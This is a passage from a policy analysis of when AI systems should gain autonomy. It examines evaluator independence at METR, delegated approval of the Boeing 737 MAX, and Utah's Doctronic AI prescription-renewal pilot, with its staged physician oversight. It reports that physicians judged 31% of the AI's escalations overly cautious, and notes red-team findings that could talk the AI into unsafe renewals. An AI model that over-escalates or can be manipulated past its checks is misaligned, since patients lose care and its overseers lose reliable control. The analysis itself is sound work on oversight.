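Current arrangements meet these conditions only partly. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. But both companies chose their evaluators, and each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security risks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable because they will see trade secrets, but the approval requirement also gives OpenAI a way to exclude a critic.

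Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. Under the policy, a reviewer's income and reputation also should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Anthropic selects reviewers in consultation with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. It has only about 35 employees to examine companies with thousands. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to a foundation whose main donors have invested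 in Anthropic.

His most convincing point is that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors represent the government, and a bank can't send them away if it dislikes their findings, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there.

The argument that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it is weaker. METR said in May that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, and in November that the company's public report had understated the acceleration. But readers can't see any criticisms an evaluator softened or left out, so a few harsh reports don't prove full independence.

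### Delegated approval of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has an audit that can stop a product. A new airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA certifies its design, so the approval is a permissive trigger for wider use. But the FAA delegates much of the certification work to the manufacturer's own engineers, whose salaries the manufacturer pays and whose promotions it decides. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX.

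Boeing was rushing to catch up with a fuel-efficient rival from Airbus. It promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training for the 737 MAX, and agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines if regulators required that training. A 2020 investigative report by the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee describes countdown clocks in a conference room and heavy pressure to cut costs and stay on schedule.

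The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and allowed it to act at lower speeds. The FAA group that decided on pilot training did not know about this change. The group agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and did not require simulator training.

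In 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. The House investigation also found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but nobody told the FAA.

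The FAA's permissive trigger (approval) fired too early for the Boeing 737 MAX, and its protective trigger (grounding) fired too late. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused the MAX's MCAS software to push a Lion Air flight's nose down repeatedly, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

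Schedule pressure doesn't explain every mistake, and some of the engineers' assumptions about pilots were common in the industry. But in a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The investigation also found cases where FAA managers overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. Approval was supposed to depend on evidence about safety, but the people who supplied and judged that evidence had strong reasons to protect the schedule.

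### Reforms and the case for delegation

The FAA defended delegating certification work to manufacturers partly on practical grounds. In 2019, its acting head told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The engineers who know most about a new aircraft usually work for the company that designed it, and a government reviewer would still depend on them for data. An expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in 2020 that delegation was sound and that removing it could make flying less safe. Delegation was also routine throughout the decade before the Ethiopian crash, when US airlines had only one passenger death in an accident.

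This defence is strong for routine work, such as checking that a seat meets a known standard, but weaker for a new system whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Congress roughly followed this distinction in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates decisions on critical systems, and it must approve the individual employees who act for it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and managers face penalties if they interfere with employees doing the FAA's work.

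Auditors of AI companies face a similar shortage of staff and expertise, so they have to rely partly on developers' own tests. For example, an auditor could accept the vendor's results for ordinary domestic invoices but run its own tests before the agent gained the power to change a supplier's bank details. The vendor would have to report every change to that power so that the auditor didn't judge it on an outdated description, as the FAA's training group did with MCAS.

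The FAA has also restored some delegation in stages. After the crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX and had its own inspectors do it instead. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue the certificates again every other week, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the weeks between. If the inspectors find more faults in their weeks than Boeing does in its own, the FAA has a reason to go back to issuing all the certificates itself.

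## Combining triggers: Utah's AI prescription renewals

Every trigger misses part of the risk, so a decision-maker may want to require several before an AI system gets more autonomy. One place to work out how to combine them is a pilot in Utah, where an AI system built by the startup Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests since January 2026. The agreement for the pilot reduces physicians' checking in three phases.

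To request a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or the pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks the patient whether the drug still works and whether they have had side effects, allergies, other medicines or recent illness. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician ("escalation" in the agreement). It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

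Normally only a licensed prescriber may renew a prescription. Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That leaves the state to decide when each phase ends.

### The signed agreement

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It sets out these phases:

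1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals to the pharmacy itself, and physicians review every one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. They also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the whole system once a year.

The permissive triggers for both phase changes count patients, so they measure exposure. The agreement also lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, how often the AI approves a request and how often pharmacists ask for a physician, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. Under a literal reading, an AI that physicians disagreed with half the time would finish phase one after 250 patients unless the Office used its judgement to stop it.

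Phase three adds benchmarks that have little to do with safety, such as customer satisfaction and the time from request to pharmacy. The AI's approval rate is ambiguous, because a higher rate could mean the system has become more accurate or just less careful.

Utah did set pass marks for two later pilots. One lets the company Legion Health renew psychiatric drugs, and the other lets Nolla Health's AI diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it:

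| Pilot | Evidence before physicians stop approving each prescription | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | 250 patients | None |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | Over 98% agreement with physicians |
| Nolla Health | Hundreds of cases, each reviewed by two physicians | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the AI to refuse or escalate. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion must then reach over 99% agreement on another 1,000 requests before physicians switch to reviewing only a sample.

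Legion's first mark allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An AI with exactly four could still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6% (the 95% upper bound). The mark is much better than none, but meeting it doesn't prove that the AI will agree with physicians 98% of the time.

### Which rule applies now

The Office has since changed Doctronic's first trigger. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office approves the move. This is why some accounts give the threshold as 250 patients and others as 250 per drug class.

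Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them. The state confirmed in April that clinicians must review phase-two renewals soon after the AI issues them. The Office lists no change to this requirement, so the agreement's rule probably still applies.

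Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the partnership began, according to Fierce Healthcare. The partnership's first term ran to October 2026, and the Office says it must decide whether to continue the partnership after that.

Counting by group is an improvement. The formulary (the list of permitted drugs) has about 190 entries, so a single count of 250 patients would have averaged little more than one case per drug. If most of them had been taking allergy pills or statins, the AI would have started renewing blood thinners on its own with hardly any evidence about them.

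The groups can still be too broad. The agreement's formulary puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause dangerous bleeding. If the Office uses these classes as its groups, 250 aspirin renewals would be enough to advance the whole class.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two supported the renewal 97% of the time.

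The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
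| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Without the number of recommendations reviewed, readers can't tell how precise the agreement rate is. If physicians agreed with 91 of 100 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. With 910 of 1,000, the range would be 89% to 93%.

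The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides by the State of Utah for the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

After about three months, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that existing safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

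### What agreement with physicians measures

Phase one records the AI's proposals before a physician corrects them, so the results reflect the AI's own work. But they measure agreement with physicians, which is only a surrogate for safety.

The 97% figure is the more favorable of the two because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had disputed. Nobody rechecked the 91% that the first physician had accepted, so the second review could not lower the approval rate.

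The second reviews still contain useful information. If each physician objected to a random 9% of renewals, both would object to the same one only about 0.8% of the time. They actually did so about 3% of the time, so some of these renewals probably had a real problem. The first physician's objection may have influenced the second, which would weaken this inference.

Both figures also depend on the information the AI collected. Physicians judged whether each renewal was appropriate from the AI's interview and the pharmacy record. If a hospital had stopped a patient's drug the week before and the patient didn't mention it, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement.

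The state acknowledges this weakness in the Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which lists what a full health record can show and a pharmacy record can't, including kidney function, recent diagnoses and reactions to a drug. The state concedes that this information is most useful in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But it points out that busy clinics often approve renewals without much individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without consulting the prescriber.

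That comparison is reasonable as a minimum standard, but some of the alternatives have their own safeguards. A pharmacist may know the patient, for example, and an emergency refill normally lasts only 30 days. The Office decided against requiring access to full records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

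Even 250 renewals without harm would show only that the harm rate was probably below about 1.2%, by the rule of three. The original count of 250 patients would have given weaker evidence. If each patient made one request and the AI recommended renewal for 72% of the requests, there would have been only 180 renewals, and the bound would have been 1.7%.

### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the program immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical decision. Patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

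The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal in phase one. It also said that practising specialists had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks.

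The reply defends phase one well but the later phases much less so, because the physician who makes phase one safe no longer approves renewals in phase two. The promise to act on missed benchmarks is also hard to assess, since the agreement doesn't define what counts as missing one. But the board's argument has a gap too, because it compares the AI with a careful physician rather than with the hurried approvals that many patients get now.

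Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, takes a position between the two. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she argues that patients do have trouble getting renewals and that the pilot should be analyzed rather than dismissed. But she found little evidence of the system's performance before launch, and no plan for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's results. She also warned that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for errors, and that automatic renewal could remove an occasion for preventive care, since physicians often use an expiring prescription to get a patient in for a check-up.

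Her point about earlier evidence is convincing. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study its founders co-wrote, which covered 500 urgent-care appointments held by video or phone. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, and Deseret News (2026) repeated the company's 99% figure when the state announced the pilot. But deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for five years.

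Utah has since responded to several of these criticisms. It published the early results, started an independent evaluation and proposed that Doctronic delete a clause saying it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It also removed flecainide from the formulary. Flecainide was one of the two drugs that raised the death rate in the CAST trial, so its inclusion on a list for routine renewal suggests that the first review of the formulary was not strict enough.

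### The catch rate in phase three

Suppose the AI issues 2,000 renewals a month, of which 1%, or 20, are harmful, and that a physician who reads a renewal recognises 80% of the harmful ones. The checks would then work like this:

| Phase | Harmful renewals that physicians recognise | When they recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16 of 20 | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| Two | 16 of 20 | Soon afterwards |
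| Three | About 1 or 2 of 20 | Up to a month later |

In phase two, physicians review as many renewals as in phase one, but they do it later. For many drugs, a physician who finds a mistake the next day can call the patient before it does much damage. In phase three, at least 90% of renewals go unreviewed, so the share of mistakes that physicians catch falls from 80% to between 4% and 8%. Even that range is optimistic, because some patients will already have been harmed before the review.

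The AI still escalates cases it classifies as complicated, patients can still ask for a physician, and pharmacists can still question any renewal. The first five months' results don't measure how many harmful renewals these checks would stop without a physician also reviewing the renewals. The state could find out during phase one by having physicians record their verdicts separately and noting which bad recommendations the pharmacist would also have questioned.

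### A combined rule

A permissive trigger for this pilot should therefore combine several conditions, and a medication group should have to meet all of them before the AI can issue that group's renewals without prior approval. The state first has to define a failure. For example, it could count a renewal as unsafe if a physician with the patient's full record judges that it should not have been issued and could cause more than minor harm. The state then has to choose a maximum rate of unsafe renewals. This section uses 0.5% for illustration, but blood thinners would need a stricter limit than allergy pills.

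**Minimum exposure and a failure bound.** The number of renewals should follow from the limit, so that the state is 95% confident that the unsafe rate is below 0.5%. A rule that tolerates no failures needs the fewest renewals, but it also rejects many good systems by bad luck:

| Unsafe renewals allowed | Renewals needed | Chance that an AI with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% |
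| 1 | 950 | 75% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 87% |
| 3 | 1,550 | 93% |

In each row, an AI with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only about a 5% chance of passing. The same AI would have a 29% chance of completing 250 renewals without a failure. As in a drug trial, the state must choose a row before it sees the data. It should also require a minimum number of renewals for each risky drug, such as apixaban, so that the AI can't pass by renewing only safer drugs like aspirin.

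**Independent review.** Clinicians whom Doctronic neither chooses nor pays should judge a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's recommendation. They should see the full records of patients who consent, because otherwise they would lack the same information the AI lacks. Planting a few invented cases in the sample, such as a patient on a blood thinner who mentions black stools, would show how often reviewers miss a warning sign.

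**No serious finding should be open.** If testers have found a way to talk the AI into an unsafe renewal, the group should stay in phase one until Doctronic has fixed the problem and the testers have tried again. The Office could accept a minor finding but should publish its reasons.

In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates and plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, so the version that handles the 250th prescription may differ from the one that handled the first. The agreement does not require retesting after these changes.

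Some updates would directly affect the measured failure rate. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing which escalations were overly cautious. Suppose a new version approves all 87 unnecessary escalations in the earlier table, but also 10% of the 193 that physicians agreed with. Questionable recommendations would increase from 22 to about 41 per 1,000 requests, even though patients would get faster service and the approval rate would rise.

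For a small update, Doctronic could replay saved interviews through the old and new versions and have physicians review only the cases where their decisions differ. This would test the new version's decisions but not its interviewing, because it might have asked different questions. A new model should therefore return to phase one, at least briefly.

The last condition, an automatic return to an earlier phase, is a protective trigger. Failing any one condition should be enough to send the AI back, even though it has to meet all of them to advance. Otherwise a good satisfaction score or a long clean record could outweigh a serious problem.

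### Demotion and expiry

The original agreement has no provision for returning a group of drugs to phase one. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the Office can ask for a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the pilot at any time for any reason. But ending the pilot would take the service away from every patient, including those whose renewals are safe, so officials will probably hesitate to do it over an ambiguous warning. Sending one group of drugs back to phase one would disrupt far fewer patients, so the state could do it sooner.

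Utah's newer pilots for acne and physical therapy have this middle step. A critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and any of these immediately returns the system to full physician review. Weber and Taneja's automatic demotion depends on the correction rate. In phase three of the Doctronic pilot, that rate would come only from the monthly sample, so the sample must be large enough to show a change in the rate.

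Suppose physicians review 200 renewals in a group each month and the AI returns to phase one if they find four unsafe ones. If the true rate of unsafe renewals is at the 0.5% limit, the trigger fires by chance in about 2% of months, which means at least once in about one year out of five. If the rate rises to 2%, the trigger has a 57% chance of firing in the first month and an 81% chance within two. With only 100 reviews a month, the chance in the first month drops to 14%.

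Reviewing a fixed number of renewals works better than reviewing the agreement's 5–10%. In a group with 300 renewals a month, 5% is 15. If 3% of renewals were unsafe, those 15 would include no unsafe ones about 63% of the time.

Evidence should also expire, as engine records do after 12 months under the ETOPS rules for aircraft. Utah's agreement gives the permission an end date, a useful safeguard because delay or inattention doesn't extend it. But the agreement sets no limit on how long a result counts. If Doctronic's term is renewed, an agreement rate from early 2026 could still support a promotion in 2027, even though the AI, its patients and the medical guidelines may all have changed by then.

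A simple rule would be to count only renewals from the past year by the current version, plus earlier ones that a replay test shows the current version handles the same way. After a demotion, the count would start again from the day Doctronic fixed the problem. The earlier failures should stay in the public record.

### The cost of waiting

Caution also has drawbacks. The Office's memorandum cites estimates that patients not taking their medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. According to the memorandum, new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI can process a renewal in minutes.

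Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. That would be about 37,500 deaths a year, or roughly 375 in Utah based on its population. The pilot could prevent far fewer, since Pavelle's estimate includes people who can't afford their medicine. Many patients also skip doses even with a full bottle at home. Gerke and colleagues, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and quoted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, ask whether the pilot addresses a clinically meaningful problem.

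The deaths are also little help in deciding when phase one should end. Patients in phase one already get renewals through the AI at any hour and without an appointment, and only have to wait for a physician to approve the result. The drawbacks of staying in phase one are therefore that wait and the physicians' time it takes, which limits how many patients Doctronic can serve and how cheaply.

If 1% of the AI's renewals are harmful and physicians catch 80% of them, ending prior approval lets eight more harmful renewals through per 1,000. The faster service has to prevent more harm than those eight cause, which it might do if physicians take four days to approve a renewal and patients run out of pills in the meantime. If physicians take an hour, the health benefit would be close to zero, and the main gain would be lower costs.

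Nobody can yet do this calculation properly. About three months in, the Office said it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. This order makes sense for protecting patients, but the state might decide on phase two without knowing how much benefit to expect from it. Doctronic could measure waiting times and missed doses during phase one at little extra cost.

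The state can also reduce the downsides of waiting by setting different requirements for different drugs. The memorandum proposes that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, start with a 30-day supply and see a physician after about 90 days. The shorter first supply also limits how long a mistake can last. Allergy pills don't need these precautions, so their renewals could reach phase two while physicians were still approving every blood thinner renewal.

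Utah faces some pressure to move quickly. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new pilots, and that in October it approved three more that could eventually operate without human review. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello said that most drugs in the Doctronic pilot are low risk, but warned that one approval can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone intended. However, the state said in its May data sheet that it wasn't rushing to make the AI less cautious, and its slow progress through phase one supports this.

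### Whether fixed rules are too brittle

Every added condition makes it more likely that bad luck will hold back a good system. If an AI has a 90% chance of meeting each of five independent conditions, it has only a 59% chance of meeting all of them. A combined rule should therefore leave out anything that doesn't measure a separate part of the risk. Customer satisfaction and time to renewal can help the state judge the benefits, but they shouldn't be conditions for removing a physician.

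Zero-tolerance rules are especially sensitive to chance. An AI that misses one hard stop in 1,000 cases would miss at least one in a run of 500, and so fail the rule, about 39% of the time. That chance of failure may be acceptable when the hard stop is for pregnancy in a patient renewing a drug that causes birth defects. Allowing a small number of misses would be more sensible for a hard stop that usually leads to an unnecessary phone call.

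Automatic demotion can also be triggered by events the AI didn't cause. Among 10,000 people who take blood pressure drugs, some will have strokes whatever the AI does. If every stroke sent the system back to phase one, it would rarely leave, and staff might look for reasons not to report them. A better rule would return only the affected group to phase one and give independent clinicians a week to decide whether the renewal could have contributed. If they missed the deadline, the group would stay in phase one.

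Utah's record offers some support for leaving decisions to the regulator's discretion. The Office replaced the count of 250 patients with a count for each medication group and removed two risky drugs, though the agreement required neither change. A rigid contract might have made these improvements harder. But both changes made the pilot stricter, and a regulator rarely needs a formula to justify adding a safeguard.

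Discretion is more dangerous when the Office uses it to loosen the rules, because by then the company has spent money, patients like the service and officials want the pilot to succeed. The Office could stay free to demote the AI or add conditions at any time, but commit to published pass marks for every promotion. If it wanted to promote a group that had missed one, it would first have to publish the result and its reasons, and give the medical board time to respond.
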